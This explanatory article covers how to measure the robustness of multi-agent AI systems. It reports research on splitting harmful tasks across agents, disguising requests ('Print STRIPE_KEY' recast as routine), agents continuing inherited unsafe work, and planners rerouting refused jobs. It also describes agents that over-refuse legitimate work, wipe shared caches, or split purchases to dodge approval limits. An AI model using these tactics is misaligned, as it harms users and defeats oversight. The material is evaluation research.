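# Measuring the Robustness of AI Agent Collectives as Whole Systems

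## What an agent collective is and how work moves through it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. An agent collective is several agents that exchange work or depend on the same models, tools or files. Companies use collectives to write software, search the web and look for security flaws, and some collectives are now large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a lead agent and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents worked through a single shared code repository and a single shared database.

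A collective is robust if it keeps finishing useful work when demand rises or a part breaks. Robustness is a property of the whole group and whatever it shares, so good agents don't guarantee it. When Martin's team ran all its agents on a single machine, problems began at about 100 agents. The team had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, disk or processor time ran out. The remedy was to give each agent a small virtual machine rather than to use a better model.

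Engineers have measured how work moves through telephone networks and websites for decades, and much of their vocabulary also applies to agent collectives. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues for borrowing it. Like computers in a network, agents in a team each hold only part of the information, work at the same time, coordinate by messages and sometimes fail. The comparison has limits, which the paper also points out. Computers exchange messages in fixed formats and mostly fail in well-defined ways, whereas agents write to each other in ordinary language and can fail by sending a fluent message that is wrong.

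### Agents, calls and sessions

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The loop starts when the agent program sends the model its instructions and a task. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file, run a test or search the web. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

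One request to a model that the agent wants answered is a call. One agent's run through the loop, from start to finish, is a session. (Published figures need some care here, because many authors count several successive requests from the same user as one session.)

A single request from a person can produce many calls to a model. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers using coding agents over about eight months and found an average of 8.8 calls and 10.8 tool uses per request. Half of the requests needed two calls or fewer, but much longer requests raised the average. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 million calls from Microsoft's Deep Research, an agent that answers questions by repeated searching. The median session had 13 calls, one session in a hundred had 160 or more, and the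 application issued 89% of the calls without a new message from a user. Counting users is therefore a poor way to estimate how much work a model has to do.

An agent delegates when it hands part of its work to another agent, which then runs its own session, with its own calls and tools. An agent can also start work that no person asked for at that moment. On the production platform that *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) examines, agents started 35.8% of all tasks, although these were lighter on average than the tasks users started.

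### Chains, planners and equals

The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which one agent gathers material, a second writes, and a third checks. Work moves in one direction, and the slowest stage limits the overall speed. If the designer has fixed the stages in advance, the number of calls per task is fairly predictable.

A planner agent removes that predictability. It splits the task, delegates the pieces to workers and assembles their results. The number of workers it starts, and so the number of calls the task makes, depends on a model's output. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), centrally controlled arrangements of this general kind dominated practice in 2025. In Anthropic's research system, for example, a lead agent starts three to five subagents in parallel and waits for all of them to finish before continuing, so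 one slow search can delay the whole task.

The third arrangement has no planner. Agents of equal standing check a shared file, claim a piece of work and record what they have done. To keep two agents from claiming the same piece, designers add a lock, a marker that only one agent can hold at a time. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that when the software company Cursor tried this, agents held locks too long or never released them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor removed the locks, but the agents then avoided the hard parts of the project. It then moved to planners with workers, which let it run hundreds of agents on one codebase.

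Locks can also work as intended and still not stop agents from duplicating work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 equal agents claim tasks by writing small text files. This worked while there were many separate faults to fix. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is in effect one giant task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

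Mieczkowski and colleagues compared the two styles under controlled conditions, with teams of up to five agents and sets of twenty programming subtasks. When the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own subtasks, the median team worked only 0.88 times as fast as a single agent, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Self-organising teams coped better with a slow member, however, because faster agents could pick up unfinished work. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of central control somewhat, because the researchers had already divided the work and no planner had to use calls to do it.

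### Inside the model server

Most agents in a collective send their calls to a model server, a machine or group of machines that runs the model for many callers at once. A call that arrives when the server is full waits in a queue. The server processes each call's prompt, which is everything the agent sent, and then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Agents send long, repetitive prompts and get short answers. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed 216 recorded sessions from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The median prompt had 25,600 tokens and the median answer had 160. About 98% of the prompt tokens had already appeared in the preceding call, as one would expect when each call resends the conversation so far plus one more tool result.

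Servers use a prompt cache to avoid reprocessing the repeated text. Processing a prompt produces intermediate results for every token. If the server keeps these in memory, it only has to process the new tokens in the next call that begins with the same text. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, measured about 0.15 seconds of prompt processing for a mid-session call whose earlier text was cached, and about 2 seconds for the same call when it wasn't. When memory runs out, the server discards the results that have gone unused the longest, so an agent that waits a while for a tool may lose its cached results.

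Capacity, the highest rate at which a system can complete work under stated conditions, depends partly on what is in the cache. A server that can complete 60 calls a minute when most prompts are in the cache may complete far fewer when they are not, even with the same hardware and model.

Demand on the system starts with the arrival rate, which is the number of new tasks that come in per minute. The offered load is the rate at which all the resulting work reaches the system, including whatever the agents add by delegating or by sending things twice. Utilisation is offered load divided by capacity. When it is above 1, the backlog grows for as long as the load lasts. Queues can still form below 1 because work tends to arrive in clumps, and the spare capacity a system needs has to be calculated.

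New agent sessions arrive whether or not the server is keeping up, but within a session, an agent can't send its next call until the previous one has returned and the tool has run. A slow server therefore makes every session last longer, and because new ones keep arriving, more are open at once, competing for the same cache.

A timeout is the longest time a caller will wait for an answer, and a retry is a further attempt at the same call after a timeout or an error. A call answered on the third attempt is one call and three attempts. Retries work well when a connection has dropped, but they can make a slow server slower. Unless the software cancels the abandoned attempt, the server works through both copies, and the second one lengthens the queue that caused the timeout.

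### A running example

The following example is invented. A software company has a collective that repairs bugs. One task, a bug report, arrives per minute. Each task makes 40 calls on average, and all the agents send their calls to one shared model server, which completes at most 60 calls per minute. In normal operation, then,

$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{1 \text{ task per minute} \times 40 \text{ calls per task}}{60 \text{ calls per minute}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

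Forty calls is realistic for this kind of work, and perhaps a little low. Huang and Liu found a median of 42 calls per session when single agents worked on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software, and the sessions that Lu and colleagues replayed averaged 33. Collectives tend to use more. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The example is also simpler than real systems because it has only one place to queue. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten agent applications and found that in five of them, tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model.

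For example, a user reports that the export button produces an empty file. A planner agent makes 4 calls to read the report and the relevant code, then delegates the repair to a coder and a new test to a tester. The coder and tester work in parallel, taking 20 and 12 calls respectively. Each call passes through the server's queue, and most of each prompt is read from the cache. The planner makes 4 more calls to combine the work and close the report, bringing the total to 40 calls for one repaired bug.

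The same task can go wrong in three ways even if no agent gives a harmful response. A refusal test would not detect any of them, because it checks whether a model declines harmful requests.

The export task can wait behind other tasks. Suppose the company ships a faulty release and ten bug reports arrive in one minute instead of the usual one. The nine extra tasks bring 360 extra calls. Ordinary work uses 40 of the server's 60 calls per minute, so clearing the extra calls at 20 per minute takes at least 18 minutes. The export task has to queue repeatedly, because 28 of its calls (the planner's and the coder's) must happen one after another. At full speed the server completes one call per second, so if 15 calls are ahead of each of those 28, the task finishes seven minutes late. The repair is just as correct, but it may be useless by then, which is why goodput, the usual measure of useful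 output, excludes work that misses its deadline. Delays get worse when the queue mixes short and long jobs. Chang and colleagues found that jobs using the same component differed in duration by a factor of up to 32, so a short job can get stuck behind a very long one.

A task can also stall because two agents are waiting for each other. The planner has paused and won't read messages until both workers report back. The tester can't tell from the bug report whether exporting an empty table should produce an empty file or an error message, so it asks the planner, as its instructions require, and waits for a reply. Neither session will ever resume, and the load on the server will be no higher than usual.

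Computer scientists call this deadlock. *SyncPlan* (2026), a method for coordinating agents, detects it by drawing an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. If the arrows form a closed loop, no agent in the loop can proceed. Using a more capable model does not necessarily prevent deadlock. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests five agents on a classic puzzle in which each needs two forks to eat and shares each fork with a neighbour. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of trials when they acted simultaneously without communicating. When agents running the same model had three rounds of messages before each move, they did not deadlock in any of 20 trials.

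Finally, the task can set off more work than the server can do. If the planner starts 50 helpers to investigate the empty file and each makes 10 calls, one broken button leads to 500 calls, which would take up the server's entire capacity for more than eight minutes. Early versions of Anthropic's research system did start 50 subagents for simple queries. Retries can also overload the server, even without delegation. If the server slows down enough that every call times out once and is sent again, one task per minute produces 80 attempts per minute, and the backlog grows although users are asking for no more than before. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and no other means of coordinating. They wrote small programs that requested a place 30 times a second.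 In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

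## What refusal tests measure and what they leave out

In most safety tests for language models, the tester sends one harmful request at a time, such as asking for help with fraud, and checks whether the model declines. This covers much of the danger from a chatbot, because it only produces replies. Agents also delete files and send messages, and a collective can fail even when no agent gives a harmful response, as the export task showed.

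### How a refusal test works

A refusal test uses a fixed set of requests that a model ought to decline. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a 320-request version of HarmBench, a widely used set. It sent each request once, with the model's randomness set to zero so that a rerun would give much the same answers. AgentHarm adapts the idea to agents, with requests that take several steps to carry out and simulated tools that the model can use for them.

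A judge then sorts the replies into refusals and compliance. Keyword matching takes the least compute but judges poorly, because a model can comply in euphemisms and a refusal often names the forbidden action. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 14 clear-cut replies that people had also labelled. Keyword matching classified half of them correctly, and a language model 86%. Language models also disagree with each other. On one set of replies from GPT-4o-mini, one judge model found compliance in 47.7% and another in 19.5%, so refusal rates from different judges are hard to compare.

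The refusal rate is the share of the test requests that the model declines:

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests declined}}{\text{harmful requests sent}}.$$

A model that declines every request scores 100% on a refusal test, so careful testers also include legitimate requests, some of which merely sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen program. The false-refusal rate is the share of these legitimate requests that the model declines. Tests for agents often don't measure this rate. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 such benchmarks and found that 24 measured safety without checking for useful work. Only one was designed to count false refusals.

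Whether an agent should refuse a request can change partway through a session. The agent may be allowed to send a sales report in the morning but not by the afternoon. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each refusal against the rules in force at that moment, so the same words count as a correct refusal if the action was prohibited and as a false one if it was allowed. Among the 13 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rates of both unsafe completions (2%) and false refusals (7%). Mistral Large 3 had the highest rates of both (58% and 33%), so a model that often refuses may be refusing the wrong things.

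### What refusal tests do well

Refusal tests take little compute, so a developer can repeat them after every change to a model. A HarmBench run needs 320 calls to the model, plus the judge's, about as many as the bug-fixing collective in the running example makes on eight tasks.

Refusal tests also compare models on equal terms, and the differences are large enough to matter. When Hu and colleagues ran HarmBench, GPT-5.4 complied with none of the harmful requests, while DeepSeek-V3.2 complied with a quarter of them.

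But the comparison holds only for the kind of behaviour the test covers. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent safety benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the rankings (0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical). Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe model on AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful, but the safest on AgentDojo, where the harmful instruction appears in material the agent reads while working.

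Perhaps the biggest advantage of refusal tests on a single model is that a failure is easy to locate, because one model gave one bad reply to one prompt. In a collective this is much harder. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that carried out the same harmful request. In one, the planner recognised the harm, but a worker that had seen only its own step went ahead. In the other, the planner did not recognise the harm and a worker refused, so the planner gave the job to another worker, which did it. A refusal rate for the whole system would record these as the same failure. Arora and colleagues instead label each run by which agent objected and whether the others took any notice.

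### Harm from ordinary requests

Nine of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed are mainly about multi-agent risks, including collusion, leaks of private data and manipulation by a compromised agent. None of them tests cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others. The survey covers work up to March 2026 and excludes benchmarks that measure only task performance, so it would not have included a pure load test of an agent system.

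SABER shows how much a refusal test can miss even with a single agent. Hu and colleagues put an agent in an isolated copy of a software project, gave it a reasonable request, and judged the run by the commands it executed and the state it left the project in. In 289 of the 716 tasks, a file or a tool's output contains malicious instructions. Another 186 have no attacker, but the agent can do the job in a safe or a risky way. In the other 241, the project contains a warning, such as a note in a README file, that the obvious approach is unsafe.

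Thirteen models each attempted every task, for a total of 9,308 runs. Of these, 64.6% ended in harm, 20.7% in safe completion and 2.2% in a justified refusal. The remaining 12.5% achieved nothing useful, which includes runs where the model refused even though it could have done the task safely.

Refusal is the wrong answer in most of these tasks, so the 2.2% refusal rate should not be judged against a target near 100%. One task asks the agent to deal with one project's old files in a shared cache. A suitable tool moves only those files into quarantine, while a quicker one empties the whole cache, including the files of two other projects. An agent that declines the request fails the task, and one that uses the quicker tool does damage even though nobody asked it for anything harmful.

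Models with good refusal scores still often caused harm in SABER. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 0.6% of HarmBench requests and no AgentHarm requests, but it caused harm in 54.7% of its SABER runs, excluding runs in which it achieved nothing useful. GPT-5.4 complied with no HarmBench requests and 1.1% of AgentHarm requests, and it caused harm in 63.9% of its SABER runs, with the same exclusion.

Hu and colleagues put a hazard into every task, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents do damage in everyday use. SABER also doesn't measure collectives. Emptying the shared cache would disrupt other agents' work in a real collective, but SABER has no other agents. Average harm varied little with the program running the agent loop, ranging from 67.8% to 70.5% across three programs on a sample of 100 tasks.

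### Inheriting another agent's unsafe work

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part together in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The incident prompted Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) to ask, in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, whether an agent that rarely starts harmful activity will continue it when another agent has started it.

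The RogueHandoff-20 benchmark has 20 scenarios drawn from office and technical work, such as approving a software release or issuing a refund. In each one, the agent has two tools for investigating, a third that does something prohibited, and a fourth that resolves the matter safely. Each model faced every scenario three times, including once with a legitimate task and once with a direct request to do the prohibited thing.

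In the remaining condition, the researchers gave the malicious request to a modified Qwen model with weakened refusals, which used both inspection tools and then called the harmful tool. They froze the session before that call could run, gave the history to the model under test as its own earlier work, and added the word "Continue". A log the agent couldn't alter showed whether the model then made the harmful call itself.

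| Model | Harm on legitimate task | Harm on direct malicious request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The direct request is in effect a small refusal test. It ranked the four models correctly but did not reliably predict how often they would do harm after a handover. For example, glm-5.3-flash did harm in only 10% of direct requests but in 40% of cases after a handover. The handover made no clear difference for Qwen, which already did what it was told in nearly every case.

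Wu and colleagues also cut the inherited history short at various points. In 60 runs with only part of the history, deepseek-v4-flash did no harm, but it also never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. A test that counted only harmful actions would have given it a perfect score.

The study is small. Each model ran each scenario once per condition, and zero harmful runs out of 20 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%. The inherited histories were synthetic and came from a single model, so messages that agents write to each other in normal work may have more or less influence. Most importantly, the experiment stops after one handover, so Wu and colleagues did not show an autonomous cascade, in which affected agents go on to affect others unaided. Predicting a cascade would require, among other things, the reproduction number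 (the mean number of further agents that each affected agent affects), which this experiment can't provide.

### Splitting a harmful task among agents

A planner can also break up a harmful request into steps that look innocent one by one, so an agent told to fill in a form, for example, has little reason to object. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. Working alone, GPT-4o refused 75% of 100 harmful browser tasks at the planning stage and completed 10%. When they split the same work between a planner and two specialists, each with only some of the browser tools, refusals at the planning stage fell to 40% and completed harmful tasks rose to 38%.

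Most of the multi-agent arrangements that Hagag and colleagues tried were more vulnerable than a single agent, but adding agents didn't always make a system less safe. When the planner worked with one executor instead of two specialists, GPT-4o completed 5% of the harmful browser tasks, half as many as it did alone. On harmful coding tasks, the same change raised completions from 9.4% to 14.4%. Routing everything through a central planner was the riskiest of three layouts for browser tasks and the least risky for coding, where a chain of agents completed 42.5% of the harmful tasks. The researchers have no explanation that covers all these results, and they recommend testing each system in the setting where it will run.

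The choice of model mattered at least as much. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks under any arrangement, and none of the harmful coding tasks. With Qwen3-VL, splitting the browser tasks between two specialists raised completions from 9% to 40%. A model that resists misuse on its own can therefore keep much of that resistance in a group, so refusal tests are still worth running. However, the study covers only malicious users, not stalled work or overload.

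Liu and colleagues found that a planner can also mask a weakness. They disguised harmful requests as routine operations, so that "Print STRIPE_KEY" (a secret payment credential) became "Validate Stripe credential mount". GPT-4o-mini complied with 43.3% of the plain requests and 64.4% of the disguised ones. When the disguised requests first went through a planner running Claude Haiku 4.5, compliance fell back to 43.3%. A tester who compared only the plain requests with the full pipeline would have seen no difference and missed the higher compliance with disguised requests.

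Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the planner's refusals because, on plain requests, GPT-4o-mini complied in 6.3% of cases when the planner had refused and in 78.6% when the planner had produced steps. But refusals can't fully explain the cancellation, because the planner refused nearly half of the plain requests and only 8.9% of the disguised ones. Its refusals can therefore account for at most 9 of the 21 points. The rest may come from other changes the planner made to the requests, or from chance.

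Other models behaved differently behind the same planner. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with the fewest plain requests of the four models tested (8.9%), but with 38.9% of the disguised requests that came through the planner. One sentence in the instructions could matter more than the choice of model. In a follow-up test, GPT-4o-mini complied 60% of the time under the standard instructions, which told it that the planner had approved the task, and 13.3% of the time when the instructions told it to evaluate the task independently.

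These results all come from 30 scenarios, small models and text replies without real tools. None of the twelve main comparisons stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But the effect of disguising a request held for three of the four models when Liu and colleagues added 84 scenarios from other benchmarks.

### When false refusals stop useful work

Refusals can protect a collective, as described so far, but they can also cause it to fail, even at refusal rates that would look excellent in a refusal test.

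Suppose the model in the running example wrongly declines 1% of legitimate calls. A task makes 40 calls. If each call carries the same 1% risk, independently of the others, then the chance that a task gets through without a single refusal is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67.$$

A third of all tasks therefore meet at least one refusal, or about 20 of the 60 bug reports that arrive each hour. For example, the tester agent might decline to write a sensible test that tries to export another customer's data. If its session then ends while the planner keeps waiting for a report, the task stalls. If every refusal ended this way, the collective would finish about 40 tasks an hour instead of 60, even without an attacker or overload.

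The 1% is an assumption, but a plausible one. Asif and colleagues measured false-refusal rates of 7% to 33% over whole interactions, which averaged 14.7 turns. If the turns were independent, those rates would correspond to roughly 0.5% to 2.7% per turn. Ordinary bug fixing should cause fewer refusals than their scenarios, which they deliberately set close to the limits of what is allowed.

The weaker assumption is that refusals are independent. Each call in a session resends most of the previous one, so a phrase that triggers one refusal will still be there in the next call. Refusals would then bunch together in a few tasks. Suppose one task in ten concerns passwords or permissions, and the model declines 10% of the calls in those tasks and none elsewhere. The average is still 1% per call, but only about 10% of tasks now include a refusal. If the model instead declined every call in one task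 out of a hundred and none elsewhere, just 1% of tasks would include one. If no task ever had more than one refusal, the figure would be 40%. The false-refusal rate per call is the same in all these cases, so an evaluator has to run whole tasks and count how many include a refusal.

The share of tasks that stay blocked also depends heavily on what an agent does after a refusal. If it rephrases the request once and the new wording has an independent 99% chance of success, 0.4% of tasks remain blocked. If rephrasing works half the time, 18% do. The extra calls add about 1% to the load in both cases. Handing the work to another agent can also help, but less so when both run the same model and receive the same text.

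The same persistence also defeats justified refusals. The planner that Arora and colleagues observed took a refused job to another worker, which would have been the right thing to do if the request had been legitimate. Suppose each worker refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the planner tries up to five workers. The chance that all five refuse is $0.9^5$, or 59%, so the collective carries out the harmful request 41% of the time, compared with the 10% that testing a single worker would suggest.

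## Deciding what counts as the system, as useful work and as failure

Before running a test, an evaluator has to decide which system to test, what it should deliver, and how to classify the tasks that go wrong. The same run of the bug-fixing collective can look excellent or poor depending on these choices, so it is best to write them down before seeing the results.

### Where the system ends

The narrowest boundary includes only the agents, with their instructions and their rules for delegating. The evaluator gives them a lightly loaded model server, so any stall probably comes from how they coordinate. A wider boundary adds the shared server under its normal load, including its queues and cache. The widest also includes the outside services the agents depend on, such as a code host, a search engine or a model that another company runs.

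A fault in an outside service can stop a collective whose own parts all work, and a test of the agents alone would miss it. At the worst point on 27 August 2026, more than half of the requests that GitHub's Copilot assistant sent to one model, Kimi K3, failed because of a fault at the company serving that model, according to GitHub's availability report for that month.

GitHub is an outside service for many collectives, whose agents store their work there as commits (saved changes) and pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project). In October 2025 the company began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to design for 30 times its current scale. In *An update on GitHub availability*, published that April, it named the rapid growth of agent-driven development since late December as the main reason. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own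 data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. Monthly commits have since reached 7.4 billion, a sixfold increase in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*.

An evaluator who looks only inside one collective can't see this growth. The bug-fixing collective might open 60 pull requests an hour both this month and last month. But each pull request can depend on Git storage, permission checks, search, notifications and databases that other customers' agents also use. Repairs can therefore slow down even though nothing inside the collective has changed.

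GitHub's accounts of its outages don't show that agents caused them. Its availability report for April 2026 attributes the search failure of 27 April to anonymous scraping from more than 600,000 internet addresses. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* says that outage happened because a component failed to scale when traffic reached a new peak. The post attributes the pressure on GitHub's systems to growth in commits, but doesn't say how much of that day's traffic came from agents.

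A wide boundary has drawbacks too. Evaluators usually can't overload another company's service, and its speed may differ from one test to the next. *MAServeBench* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for servers that run multi-agent systems, avoids these problems by replaying recorded work, with each tool returning its recorded result after its recorded delay. This makes comparisons repeatable, but a recorded service never slows down, however many agents call it. An evaluator who uses replay has in effect left that service outside the boundary and should say so.

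A test report should also list the hardware and software versions. As Chang and colleagues point out, the same application can seem limited by its model on a slow model server and by its tools on a slow tool machine.

### What counts as useful work

A task is finished when whoever asked for it can use the result, so the timer should run until then. On 20 August, GitHub's cloud agents kept completing their tasks while a database fault delayed the status and results for at least 54 organisations. A timer inside the agents would have recorded normal work, while a user or a planner agent waiting for the result would have seen an unfinished task.

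The result must also be correct, and the evaluator needs to verify this with a check the agents can't write or alter. For the export bug, a hidden test could compare the exported file with the table on the screen.

There are at least two sensible ways to set a deadline. *MARS* (2026), which describes a system for serving agents, gives each task a fixed multiple of the time it takes when it runs alone, three times in one comparison. This isolates the effect of crowding, but at that multiple a collective that needs two hours for a repair on an idle server would get six hours on a busy one. If users need the repair sooner, the deadline should be based on their needs. Qiu and colleagues fix a deadline for each class of task before they compare systems, so nobody can later choose one that makes a system look better. For the running example, suppose the deadline is 20 minutes after the bug report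 arrives.

The last item is a list of prohibited actions. For bug fixing, it might include reading customers' passwords, disabling a failing test and deleting another project's files. The list has to include actions the agents could plausibly take while doing legitimate work, because most of the damage in SABER happened during such work.

With these definitions, goodput over a period of length $T$ is

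$$\text{goodput} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i\, s_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks accepted during the period. For task $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the result is correct, $d_i$ is 1 if it arrives by the deadline, and $s_i$ is 1 if no agent took a prohibited action along the way. Otherwise each is 0. Because the three are multiplied, failing any one of them removes the task from goodput. The evaluator has to keep watching after the period ends, since the last tasks accepted still have time left before their deadlines.

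Published figures called goodput often measure less than this. *When Does Decomposition Help?* (2026) counts requests to a model server that meet two time limits, one for the first token and one for the whole answer. *MARS* counts whole tasks, but its formula checks only whether they meet the deadline. Neither formula would detect a wrong repair. A request-level figure can also miss a deadlock, because the planner and the tester can be stuck waiting for each other even if every call they have made came back on time.

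### One outcome per task

Goodput measures the rate of useful work but not what happened to the remaining tasks, so the evaluator also sorts every accepted task into exactly one of eight outcomes. A task counts as accepted once the collective has logged it, even if the system then rejects it. Otherwise a collective could improve its figures by rejecting tasks.

The order of the checks matters because a task can go wrong in several ways at once. If any agent took a prohibited action, the task is harmful, even if the repair works. Of the remaining tasks that produced a result, those that fail the correctness check are wrong, and the others finished either in time or late. A task with no result was refused if it ended because a model declined it, shed if the system rejected it to protect other work, and safely stopped if an agent, a rule or a person halted it on purpose and left everything in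 order. Any other task that has stopped making progress has stalled. If a few tasks are still progressing when observation ends and their deadlines have passed, the evaluator can group them with the late ones and state how many were unfinished.

The table shows three invented runs of the bug-fixing collective, each with 100 bug reports arriving over 100 minutes. Twelve repairs finish late in run A, and the same twelve stall in run B. In run C, the company has removed the tester agent.

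| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished in time | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Finished late | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | 9 | 9 | 40 |
| Refused | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Shed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Safely stopped | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Stalled | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Harmful | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **Completion rate** | 83% | 71% | 97% |
| **Mean latency (minutes)** | 13.8 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| **Goodput (tasks per hour)** | 36 | 36 | 30 |

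The completion rate is the share of reports that the collective closed, which here includes those closed with a wrong or harmful repair. Mean latency is the average time to close those reports, assuming that repairs take an average of 10 minutes if they finish in time, 40 if late, 6 if wrong and 5 if harmful.

The collective performs worse in run B than in run A, but its average latency is almost a third lower because the slow tasks no longer finish and so drop out of the average. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents manage changing workloads, warns of a system that "finishes faster by leaving tasks unfinished", so it calculates its success rate over all tasks, including those that never finish. Run C has the best completion rate and latency, but also the lowest goodput and the most harm.

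Goodput is also incomplete, because it is the same in runs A and B even though users in run A received twelve more correct repairs. Some of them were probably glad to have a repair even after 40 minutes. The full list of outcomes is therefore worth publishing alongside the three summary figures.

Real incidents can be hard to classify. On 9 April, a faulty rate limit at GitHub delayed about 84% of requests for new agent sessions, with waits of up to 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. GitHub processed the delayed jobs once service resumed, so a completion rate taken the next day would have missed much of the problem. On 6 August, machines that run automated jobs got stuck retrying jobs that were no longer valid and failed to pick up real work. The machines were active throughout the stall, so checking for activity is not enough to detect one.

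### Failures that throughput measures miss

The eight outcomes describe what happened to a task but not why it happened. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six mechanisms, called failure modes, by which a collective run by a single organisation can fail. A single failure mode can lead to several outcomes, some of which leave throughput looking normal.

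Communication failures and deficient theory of mind, two of the six mechanisms, often show up as stalls. The first includes lost information and conversations that repeat without progress. The second means that an agent wrongly models what others know or intend to do. For example, if one agent needs a tool that another has and neither realises that they should coordinate, the task stops. Both mechanisms can also produce harmful results quickly. In one invented example, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A second agent takes this to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation.

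The other four kinds of failure are harder to detect from throughput. In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, after which other agents order materials, book overtime and hire trucks. Every agent finishes its work, and the number of completed tasks might even rise.

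Monoculture collapse happens when agents built on the same or similar models share a weakness. Five fraud-detection agents may all approve the same fraudulent payment, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Conformity bias can also lead to false consensus, but in this case the agents influence each other, so one that started with the right answer may give it up. Either problem could make a collective faster, because agents that agree need fewer rounds of discussion.

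When agents have mixed motives, they meet their own targets at the expense of the organisation. In another invented case, one purchasing agent's target is to keep the shelves full and another's is to conserve cash. The first splits its purchases into $9,999 orders to stay below an approval limit, so the company loses its bulk discounts. A throughput measure would count the extra orders as extra work.

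The correctness term in goodput can catch many of these failures, but only if the check is independent of the agents. Suppose the coder and the tester run the same model and both wrongly assume that the export button should produce an empty file when a filter is on. The tester writes a test for that behaviour, the coder's repair passes it, and the collective closes the report within ten minutes. If the evaluator relies on the tester's verdict, the faulty repair counts as goodput.

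GitHub had a comparable problem that involved no disagreement among agents. On 23 April, a fault in the tool that merges pull requests silently undid earlier changes, affecting 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. GitHub learned of the fault from customers. The Stack quotes the company as saying that its automated monitoring missed the fault because the fault affected correctness rather than availability.

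Reid and colleagues suggest testing directly for false consensus by giving agents factual questions along with invented answers attributed to their peers, then measuring how often the agents abandon a correct answer. To test for monoculture, they suggest giving all the agents the same unfamiliar cases and comparing their errors. They caution that agents may behave differently in deployment than in these tests. Their examples are hypothetical, and little public data on real failures existed when they wrote in July 2025, so the six failure modes are more useful as a list of things to look for than as a guide to how often each occurs.

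### When stopping is the right outcome

Someone who works on AI safety might object to this whole approach because availability, the share of time a system responds as it should, is not the same as safety. A collective that halts when it finds a customer's password in a log file may be doing what its owner wants, and an evaluator who rewards output could push developers to remove the safeguards that make it halt.

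*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes a related argument about laboratory safety. Suppose a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss a hazard only $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$ of the time. An assistant that often raises false alarms can still be worth having, because a false alarm wastes some time whereas a missed hazard can kill people. For a collective, this reasoning favours agents that stop and ask, and it also puts the human reviewer inside the system boundary.

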